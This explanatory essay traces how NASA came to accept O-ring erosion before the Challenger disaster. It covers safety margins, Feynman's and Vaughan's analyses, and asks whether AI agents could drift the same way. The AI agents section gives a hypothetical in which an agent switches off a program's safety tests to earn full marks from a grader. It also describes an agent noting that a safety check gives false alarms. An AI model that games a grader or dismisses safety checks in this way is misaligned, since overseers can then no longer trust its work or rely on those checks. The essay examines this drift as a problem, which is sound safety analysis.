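# Normalization of deviance: how accepted anomalies erode safety margins, and whether AI agents could drift the same way

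## Safety margins, anomalies and permission to proceed

Competent people who follow their own rules can come to accept a danger they would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people start to treat a known departure from their own safety standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened so far. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had launched the shuttle even though engineers had seen damage to the boosters' rubber seals on earlier flights. A further question is whether something similar can happen to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, or to the people who build and use them.

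### Safety margins and safety factors

A safety margin is the distance designers leave between the conditions they expect and the point of failure, to cover what they do not know. A bridge may one day carry a heavier load than anyone foresaw, its steel may contain a hidden flaw, or the theory used to predict its strength may be wrong. Safety margins are also used well outside structural engineering. Air traffic rules keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Regulators often set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains this factor of 100 in an encyclopedia entry, *Safety Factors*, as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for the differences among people.

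A safety factor is the load at which a part fails divided by the load that designers expect it to bear. If a crane hook breaks at 20 tonnes and will never lift more than 10, its safety factor is 2 and its margin is 10 tonnes. One part can have several factors, because it can fail in several ways. For steel, ASCE's *Seeing the whole picture* (2026), a safety column from the American Society of Civil Engineers, gives 1.67 against yielding (permanent stretching) and 2.00 against rupture. A steel member that starts to yield at 167 tonnes and tears at 200 may therefore carry up to 100 tonnes.

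Aircraft and spacecraft have lower factors of safety because extra strength adds weight. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, gives 1.5 as the legal factor for aircraft and 1.4 as the factor for various spacecraft. They calculate that cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would reduce an aircraft's structural weight by 10.5 percent, which makes a lower factor tempting.

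NASA also uses "margin of safety" in a narrower sense, for the strength left over once a part has satisfied its required factor. The formula in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) is:

margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × safety factor) − 1

The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect in service. A bracket with a limit load of 1,000 kilograms and a required safety factor of 1.4 must hold 1,400 kilograms. If it breaks at 1,540 kilograms, its margin of safety, as NASA defines the term, is 0.10, or 10 percent. A margin of zero would still pass, because the bracket would hold 1.4 times the limit load.

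All of this assumes that the part carries its expected load undamaged. Aircraft designers have worked to that condition since the 1930s, according to Zipay and colleagues, requiring that a structure show no harmful permanent deformation at the limit load. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, explained why the condition matters by imagining a bridge built to carry its expected load without cracking. Suppose that load cracks a beam a third of the way through. Feynman argued that the bridge would then have no safety factor, though someone might claim a factor of three because the crack would have to go three times as deep to bring the beam down. The design would already have failed, and nobody who couldn't explain the first crack could predict how deep the next one would go.

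Engineers disagree about what a safety factor covers. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) lists five things: higher loads or worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. He stresses that the last three resist any estimate of probability. Zipay and colleagues reject most of that list for aircraft and spacecraft. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They argue that faulty analysis, variable materials and manufacturing mistakes each need their own remedy, and that it is luck if spare strength saves a badly made part.

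This disagreement arises partly because a bridge builder can add steel to guard against the unknown much more cheaply than a spacecraft designer can. The narrower view still matters, because a part has only one reserve of strength, and an engineer who counts it as cover for a known defect cannot count it again for a violent gust. In 1966 turbulence over Japan loaded a Boeing 707 far beyond its design limit, and the aircraft broke up. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, but held together long enough for the captain to regain control.

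Extra strength is of little use if a part can fail outright, so designers also rely on redundancy, which NASA's (2018) glossary of safety terms defines as the use of more than one independent means to accomplish a given function. Independence is the harder requirement to meet. Two pumps on the same power cable, for example, will both stop if the cable fails. Hansson argues that improving the first barrier does not justify weakening the second, and he uses the Titanic as an example. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

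### The shuttle and its reviews

The space shuttle had three major components, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*. The orbiter, a winged craft about the size of a small airliner, carried the crew and the three main engines. A large external tank, covered in an inch of sprayed-on foam, fed those engines and burned up in the atmosphere after each launch. Two solid rocket boosters provided most of the lift for the first two minutes, then came down by parachute for reuse. Each booster had joints along its length because workers assembled it at the launch site from steel segments, which had been filled with propellant in Utah and sent by rail, according to *From Earth to Orbit*.

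Every launch needed approval through a chain of flight readiness reviews, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates at Level III, and the shuttle program manager in Houston did so at Level II. About two weeks before launch, NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I review. Another meeting a day before launch covered unfinished work, new or continuing anomalies and the weather. Senior managers could consider only what the lower levels reported to them. The paperwork also identified the parts that most needed attention. "Criticality 1" meant a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill its crew.

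### Anomalies, near misses and waivers

An anomaly is behaviour that the design did not predict, whether or not it caused harm. NASA defines it as an unexpected event outside the certified limits or expectations for the hardware. Zipay and colleagues describe an example from the first shuttle flight. The pressure wave from the boosters' ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected, and it matched a frequency at which the orbiter naturally bends. Inspectors later found a buckled strut in the forward thruster system. Although the crew had come home safely, NASA replaced the strut and used water to suppress the pressure wave on later missions.

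A near miss is an event that ended well but could have ended in disaster with slightly different luck, so people who look only at the outcome will count it as a success. NASA's closest term is "close call", which requires that the actual harm be small, at most first aid or less than $20,000 in damage, and that the potential harm be large enough to count as a mishap. Many anomalies, such as an odd gauge reading, are not near misses. A near miss can also happen when every part works as designed, as when two aircraft pass too close because someone misheard an instruction.

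A waiver is formal permission to proceed although a project does not meet a stated requirement. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), the rule now in force, requires staff to comply with every requirement unless the responsible authority formally grants relief. NASA regards requests for relief as an expected part of setting sound requirements. Applicants must justify the departure, state how it changes the risk to the crew and the mission, say when or whether the project will comply, and describe how they will manage the risk in the meantime. If human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokespersons, must formally agree to it.

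That rule came long after the shuttle accidents, but it shows how a good waiver works. The requirement stays in place, the departure from it remains visible as an exception, and a named person has accepted the added risk. A waiver gives much weaker protection if officials renew it flight after flight for the same unexplained fault.

### Fixed standards and moving baselines

Under a fixed standard, people compare each new result with the original requirement, whereas under a moving baseline they compare it with whatever they last accepted. Suppose a rule allows no wear on a part, but an inspector accepts 1 millimetre because the part still worked. If the wear is 1.5 millimetres at the next inspection and 2 millimetres at the one after, each result is only half a millimetre worse than the one before. Each decision therefore looks modest, even though the part ends up with 2 millimetres of wear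 under a rule that allows none.

Feynman described how NASA relaxed its certification rule for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule, taken from the practice of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, a safety factor of 2. Mechanics had to replace major parts so often that NASA applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counts a cracked blade as a failure, so a factor of 2 would have put the limit near 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375.

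Two turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Defenders of the new 1,375-second limit could still make it sound cautious, because it was less than half the 3,800 seconds that another turbine had run without cracks. Their argument ultimately depended on a new definition of failure, which counted only completely fractured blades. By that definition, no engine had yet failed. Feynman conceded that the reasoning might be right, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and lost none, and the main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. But NASA had given up its safety margin against cracks that grew faster than expected.

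A baseline can also move when people keep using a permission without the conditions attached to it. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers early in the shuttle program agreed that a calculated safety factor of 2.0 was enough to certify modifications to certain Air Force payloads that had already passed full strength tests. The figure spread among payload designers, who often used it as a working rule for untested structures, a practice Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable.

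### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers create it by using large amounts of text to adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters. They then connect the model to tools so that its output can be a command, such as one to run code, open a file or send a message. Surrounding software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next command. One task may take hundreds of these rounds. The agent usually works under constraints, which are rules about what it must or must not do during the task, such as leaving live customer data alone.

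The context is the text that the model receives at each step, including the instructions, the constraints, the commands so far and their results. In ordinary use the model's parameters stay fixed, so the agent can use information from earlier steps only if it is in the context or in files and other records that its tools can reach. The context has a maximum length, so in a long task the software may cut or summarize the older parts, and a constraint stated at the start can be lost.

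An agent normally starts a new task with a fresh context. Some systems add a stored memory of notes, which the software keeps outside the model and inserts into the context of later tasks. If an agent saves a note that a certain safety check always gives false alarms, that note can affect its behaviour next week, even though the model has not changed.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The change carries over into later tasks even when nothing in the context refers to it. What the model learns depends on what the grader checks. Suppose an agent must repair a program without switching off the program's safety tests, but the grader checks only whether the program runs. An attempt that switches off the tests can earn full marks, so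 training favours the shortcut. If the grader also checked that the tests were still on, the same training would make the shortcut less likely.

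## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage before Challenger

The O-ring seals that failed on Challenger had a known problem since 1977, when a test before the first shuttle flight showed that the joints around them moved the wrong way under pressure. The standard then was that hot gas should never touch the seals. By January 1986, hot gas had burned or heated them on 14 of the shuttle's 24 flights, and managers had come to treat new damage as ordinary. They had relaxed the standard in several steps, justifying each with a separate argument for continuing to fly.

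### The joint and its seals

Morton Thiokol built the boosters' motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Where two steel segments of a booster met, a tongue on the upper one (the tang) fitted into a groove on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup called the secondary, ran around the booster and sealed the gap between the steel surfaces. Each was about a quarter of an inch thick. Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the propellant and the primary ring. Thiokol expected the pressure of ignition to push the putty outward, squeeze the air behind it and force the primary ring tightly into the gap.

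Workers put these joints together at the launch site, so engineers called them field joints. A similar joint, also with two O-rings, attached the nozzle.

Thiokol based the design on the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with only one O-ring in each joint. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the gas away from the ring, while the shuttle had only putty there. The shuttle's tang was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and bent more easily. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to reach the rings, much less burn them, according to *An Accident Rooted in History* by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

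### Warnings before the first flight

In September 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The tang and the clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch, because the thin case walls bulged outward on either side of the stiffer joint. The engineers had expected the two parts to bend toward each other and grip the rings harder. The bending apart, which engineers called "joint rotation", loosened the rings in the first fraction of a second after ignition, when they most needed to seal.

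Thiokol didn't accept that the design was at fault. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in Marshall's official history, the company had put the same case and rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and the rings leaked only in the last few. Its engineers concluded that the repetition had worn the rings out, and that careful assembly and thin metal shims would keep a flight motor from leaking.

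Engineers at Marshall disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief, John Miller, to sign. In the January 1978 memo, they warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, a year later, they added that the secondary ring could completely lose contact with the surface it was meant to seal. The commission found no reply to either memo. Ray also took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, and engineers at one told him the ring was being used beyond its intended design.

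Marshall's managers responded that full-size motors kept firing on the test stand without a leak, seven times by 1980. Their center's experience was mostly with liquid-fuel rockets, so they tended to trust Thiokol's reading of the data. But the firings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test motors lay on their sides and engineers crawled inside after assembly to pack extra putty into any gaps, which nobody could do with a motor stacked for flight.

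Ray and his colleagues wanted a redesigned joint for later missions, but they never asked NASA to ground the shuttle. When managers refused the redesign, the engineers pressed for stricter assembly. Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer, recalled that after repeated refusals they accepted that the joint would not change and did the best they could with it.

In 1980 a NASA committee reviewed the shuttle's readiness to fly and asked for more tests of the joint, including full-scale firings with propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The shuttle program replied that the tests already done or scheduled were enough. That November NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning it had a backup. But NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later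 managed the shuttle program, told the commission that he would have rated such a part Criticality 1, meaning it had no backup.

### The first damage and the loss of the backup

The second shuttle flight, STS-2, came back in November 1981 with a primary O-ring burned to a depth of 0.053 inch, about a fifth of its thickness. No field-joint ring recovered before the Challenger accident had deeper damage. Marshall's engineers blamed a pencil-wide hole in the putty that had let a jet of gas through. They planned to refrigerate the putty before assembly so it would be less tacky and leave fewer gaps.

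The explanation was plausible, and Thiokol's later tests supported it. But under the standard, gas should not have reached the rings at all, and this violation drew little attention within the organization. Marshall notified NASA headquarters of the damage, but Marshall's managers left it out of the top-level readiness review for the next flight and did not enter it in the center's problem-tracking system.

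New pressure tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on December 17 they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. A 1977 program rule required most shuttle systems to survive the failure of any one component, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials said that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and told the commission that the boosters had seemed among the "least worrisome things" in the program.

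The case for the waiver rested on the Titan, which flew with one ring, and on the tests and flights in which the primary ring had held. As a waiver should, it kept the rule, recorded the exception and described the possible result, which was the loss of the vehicle and crew. But the managers who approved it didn't believe that description. Glynn Lunney, who then ran the shuttle program in Houston, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals most of the time. Managers at Marshall thought the backup would fail only if every part was at the worst end of its permitted dimensions. None of them wrote these assumptions into the waiver, and for nearly three years they continued to rely on the second seal, contrary to their own paperwork.

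### From no erosion to "acceptable" erosion

The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two primary rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint, eroding each by about 0.04 inch. Thiokol and Marshall now used numbers to argue that the damage was acceptable. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through the putty could erode a ring by 0.090 inch at most. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut out of it had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure inside the motor. Since the worst expected damage was smaller than the damage a ring could survive, they recommended flying, and headquarters agreed.

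According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall relaxed its original standard of no erosion to "acceptable erosion". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later said the joint "wasn't performing to the standards that we set for ourselves". But he saw the problem as eroding rings rather than leaking joints, because every damaged ring had sealed so far.

The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inch is about 5.5 percent, and it covered only damage from a jet striking a ring that had already sealed. If a ring did not seal in time, gas would flow around it, which engineers called blow-by, and burn it much faster. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, reminded Mulloy that if the primary ring burned through, the secondary would face the same kind of jet. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not justified its confidence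 in a damaged ring.

NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984 but did not make it a condition of the next launch. Thiokol and Marshall responded in August 1985, after nine more flights.

Meanwhile, a change to the leak test, meant to make the joint safer, was adding to the damage. After assembling a joint, workers pumped gas between the two rings to check that they sealed. The original putty had gone out of production, and the replacement, first used in August 1983, could hold back low pressure by itself, hiding a faulty ring. Engineers therefore raised the test pressure from 50 psi to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could direct a jet of hot gas at the primary ring.

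Field joints had only one damaged ring in the first nine flights, when the test pressure was 50 or 100 psi. After the increase to 200 psi, more than half the flights had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with O-ring damage or other anomalies rose from 12 percent at 50 psi to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. The putty also changed at nearly the same time, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. But Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had suggested the connection in April 1984, and both he and Mulloy told the commission that they had known about it. They kept the higher pressure because they thought an undetected bad ring was more dangerous than an eroded good one. That was a defensible choice between two risks, but it made O-ring damage routine.

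### The flights of 1985

The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, was the coldest yet, with O-rings at 53°F. Gas had blown past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat had reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, found the grease between the rings black as coal. He explained that a ring in that condition had to seal the joint before it burned away.

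Mulloy sent Thiokol an urgent request for the full history of O-ring damage. In its reply, the company named cold as a contributing factor for the first time, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis was 18 pages long at one of Marshall's internal reviews, but only a page or two at the top-level review, with no mention of temperature. Mulloy's briefing called the damage an acceptable risk partly because of "redundancy", which NASA had officially ruled out two years earlier.

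The table shows how the language changed. It draws on the commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix that compares the damage on each flight with what managers reported afterwards.

| Flight | O-ring damage | Description at the top-level review |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Field joint, 0.053 inch | Not mentioned |
| 10th, February 1984 | Field joint, 0.040 inch; nozzle joint, 0.039 inch | "Acceptable" |
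| 12th, August 1984 | Field joint, 0.028 inch; nozzle joint, 0.046 inch, with the first blow-by | "Allowable" |
| 15th, January 1985 | Two field joints, up to 0.038 inch; blow-by; heat on a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17th, April 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.171 inch on the primary ring and 0.032 inch on the secondary | "Closed" |
| 20th, August 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.064 inch | "Within experience base" |
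| 22nd, October 1985 | Nozzle joint, 0.075 inch; blow-by in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23rd, November 1985 | Both nozzle joints, up to 0.039 inch; blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" (61-B was NASA's code for the flight) |

Managers changed the test they applied to O-ring damage, although the damage did not get steadily worse and, in the field joints, never again reached its 1981 depth. In 1984 they compared the damage with a calculated limit, and by late 1985 they were comparing it with earlier damage. Mulloy later explained that once NASA had accepted erosion and come to expect it, nobody considered it an anomaly that needed fixing before the next flight. Aldrich told the commission that projects had to send his office a report on every flight anomaly, but Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly, so no reports on it arrived.

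The damage from the seventeenth flight should have been the hardest to explain away. When Thiokol took apart the flight's left nozzle in June 1985, engineers found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. Mulloy argued that the calculation was still valid because it applied only to rings that sealed. He thought that the 100 psi test had been too weak to reveal a bad ring behind the putty, and that testing every nozzle at 200 psi would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the commission, asked why a failed analysis of the nozzle joint had not made him doubt the analysis of the field joint. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger test. Two years later he told an interviewer that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgment,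 it was accepting the damage from this flight.

In July 1985 Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint required him to check whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. Under that reading, each damaged ring that still sealed either widened or confirmed the range of acceptable damage. The officials above Marshall who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

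The constraint then disappeared from the records. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to clear long-standing items from the problem list, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked Russell why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, Marshall staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected the proposal. Because of the entry, Challenger flew five days later without a recorded waiver of the constraint.

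Work on the joint continued during this period. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 new steel segments with a lip that would stop the joint from opening, and in August Thiokol set up a task force. But the company gave it only five full-time engineers out of 2,500. Robert Ebeling, who managed the group, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" Boisjoly had already warned Thiokol's head of engineering that a failure like the one in the nozzle could happen in a field joint and kill the crew. He said it had been a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while looking for a solution.

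At the August briefing at headquarters, Thiokol and Marshall described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a remedy. The commission judged that the history of O-ring damage they presented was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch.

### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures as low as 18°F overnight at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers had reason to worry about the effect on the O-rings. In a laboratory test the year before, they had compressed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, much as the steel surfaces separate at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they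 stopped the test after ten minutes.

That evening they presented their case by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site. They argued that cold rubber would move into the gap more slowly, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

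Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern. Decades later, in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Russell said the engineers had not been on rock-solid ground, although the damage in the cold had been far more severe. Neither side had a chart of temperature against damage for all the flights, including the undamaged ones. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April to launch.

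The 53°F limit was open to challenge because Thiokol's engineers had taken it from the coldest previous flight. No test had shown that the joint was safe at that temperature, and that flight had the worst blow-by on record. Like the managers, the engineers were relying on past flights to decide what was safe, though they did so more cautiously.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. During the break Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, argued with the NASA managers there. He cited a limit that did not depend on the last flight: as he understood it, the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F, and the forecast was well below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this made no sense, because so much propellant would hardly cool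 even in hours of extreme cold, regardless of what happened to the seals.

In Utah, meanwhile, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then agreed to recommend launching. Thiokol had commercial reasons to please NASA. According to The Public's Radio, its contract was worth $800 million, was due for renewal that year, and imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch.

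Lund also explained to the commission that contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but that night he felt that Thiokol had to show that it was not. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

Marshall's managers denied it. They said they had questioned the data as they would at any review and needed solid evidence to overturn a rationale that had supported earlier flights. They also did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. When Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked for further comments at the end of the call, nobody spoke. But Marshall's resident manager at the launch site gave Thiokol's account some support. He told a Thiokol colleague that evening that he was surprised, because Marshall was usually more conservative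 than Thiokol.

Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring issue settled at his level because the launch would break no written rule on joint temperature. The launch director later said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation.

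### The accident and the commission's findings

The air was 36°F when Challenger lifted off the next morning. In *The Cause of the Accident*, the commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke came from the joint within a second of ignition. A flame appeared after about 58 seconds and reached the external tank, and 73 seconds into the flight the vehicle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, part dimensions and wear from reuse. The joint had never worked as its designers intended, and the cold that morning made failure much more likely.

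The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'" It criticized the practice of tracking only problems that fell outside earlier experience, which let a serious, recurring fault drop out of the tracking system. It also found that Marshall tended to keep problems to itself, and that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation against launching to accommodate a major customer.

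*The Challenger Accident* disputes part of this, arguing that the commission interpreted earlier events in hindsight and gave too little weight to the successful tests. It says Marshall's managers kept quiet about contrary evidence because they were convinced the joint was safe, not because they had conspired to hide a danger they recognized. The chapter concedes that their confidence rested on weak engineering analysis.

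The documents support an explanation between the two. Managers left important information out of their reports, especially the effect of cold and the launch constraint. But many people who knew about the damage believed the argument for flying, including some at headquarters who had heard it in detail. Better communication might have stopped the Challenger launch, since several senior officials said they would have objected had they known. It would have made less difference to the earlier decisions, in which officials heard about the erosion and accepted it. Vaughan's later reinterpretation starts from those decisions.

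### Feynman's three cases

In its final recommendation, Thiokol claimed that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst previous erosion. In tests, a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed, and the deepest field-joint erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 was 0.038 inch. Even the arithmetic was generous, because the damage in 1981 was deeper and would have reduced the ratio to about 2.4.

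Feynman rejected calling this a safety factor. The joint had already failed to work as its designers intended, like a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The ratio could be reassuring only to someone who knew why the erosion had stopped where it did, but the erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood.

He also examined the mathematical model behind the erosion estimates. In the model, the amount of rubber lost depended on the heat of the gas jet raised to the power 0.58, an exponent chosen because it best fit data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the value on the fitted curve and others at half, so real erosion could be double the prediction even before accounting for the unknown strength of the jet. With errors that large, a gap of 5.5 percent between predicted and tolerable damage offered no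 real protection.

Feynman found the same problem outside the boosters, in the turbine blades of the main engines. The relaxed limit on the blades' running time was 1,375 seconds, the point at which the earliest crack then known had been found. But that crack could have started sooner, because inspectors had last seen the blades intact at 1,100 seconds, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran past the limit cracked. Keeping the limit high mattered because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to it by the end of the flight. Engineers may have eventually solved the problem, since blades with a new shape, a treated surface and added insulation had not yet cracked.

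The group that checked the shuttle's flight software worked differently. The software had more than 250,000 lines of code. Programmers tested each new line, then each section, then the complete system, and a separate team tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. That team had found errors only about six times. The group treated each error as very serious and traced its cause, even though it had harmed nobody. Feynman saw no sign there of people "gradually fooling" themselves while their standards slipped.

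The software group could run a complete program in a simulator again and again, while every full-scale booster firing was expensive. Testing costs explain only part of the difference, because the group also counted an unexpected result as a failure before it caused any damage, and had people who had not written the code look for such results. Feynman found less care elsewhere in the shuttle's electronics. Certain temperature sensors sometimes failed, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch. It used one of the unreliable sensors again on a later flight. Managers had recently suggested cutting back even the software group's expensive tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

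## What Vaughan meant by normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident for a book on misconduct in organizations. She wanted a case from outside business, and she thought NASA's managers had broken their own safety rules. But she found less misconduct as she read further into the records. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that managers and engineers had followed NASA's rules and still reached a disastrous decision.

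Vaughan gave her plainest definition a year later in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for people who fight wildfires. She used "normalized" to mean that people first saw information as a signal of danger, considered it, and then reinterpreted it as acceptable in an official decision. In this case, the information was evidence that the design was not performing as predicted.

The hardware therefore deviated first. The people who approved the flights were conforming to their workplace's expectations. Later users of the term often miss this because "deviance" sounds like misbehaviour. Vaughan also applied the word to conduct, but from an outsider's point of view. She told Davies (1996), in an interview for Times Higher Education, that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to the people inside an organization.

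### The explanation she rejected

Many people concluded from the Rogers Commission's report that managers under schedule pressure knew the Challenger launch was dangerous, weighed the danger against a delay, and broke the rules to launch. Vaughan called this the theory of the "amorally calculating manager". It was also her own first hypothesis, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

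To test it, she chose the three most controversial alleged rule violations and compared them with NASA's written procedures. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) wrote that she discovered in the thirteenth month of the project that all three actions had complied with the rules. She then started again and reconstructed the history of the boosters one decision at a time, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

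Vaughan found that much of the apparent wrongdoing was ordinary NASA practice. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that the review had allowed. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", so they were angry that Lawrence Mulloy had repeatedly waived the constraint on the boosters. She also found that the phrase "acceptable risk", which Feynman took as a sign that NASA was playing Russian roulette when he saw it in the booster charts, appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle. A 1981 NASA document required engineers to decide before every flight whether the remaining risks were acceptable, and the phrase showed that they had done so.

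The managers also did not behave like gamblers. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier caused another flight to be delayed by two months. Managers could also have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still below the 53°F limit that Thiokol's engineers wanted, but waiting would have been an easy precaution for anyone who privately believed the morning was too dangerous.

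This evidence counts heavily against the idea that managers knowingly gambled. Vaughan's claim that they obeyed every launch rule is harder to accept, because Challenger flew without a recorded waiver of the constraint. The waiver was missing because of a clerical error rather than a gamble, but compliance was still imperfect.

How an organization should respond to an accident depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If a few reckless managers caused it, the organization can replace them. Vaughan thought their successors would face the same pressures and make the same kind of decision.

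### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found that the people responsible for the boosters went through the same five steps when a flight came back with O-ring damage. The nozzle damage that engineers discovered in June 1985 shows the whole sequence:

1. A signal of danger appears. Engineers found that a primary ring had never sealed and that gas had reached the backup.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger. In July, Marshall imposed the launch constraint.
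3. Engineers and managers review the evidence. They blamed a leak test that had been too weak to reveal a bad ring, and concluded that a stronger test would prevent a repeat.
4. Officials accept the risk. Mulloy waived the constraint.
5. The shuttle flies. It came back safely, and the next review could count that flight as evidence.

The weakness in this procedure, which is careful on paper, was the standard people used in the third step. According to Vaughan, the first decision to accept damage set a numerical limit, and a successful flight then turned that decision into a precedent. Later reviewers compared new damage with what NASA had already accepted, and no longer asked whether gas should be touching the rings at all.

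Each change looked small because reviewers used the last accepted case as their baseline, and the procedure gave nobody a reason to measure the total distance from the original standard.

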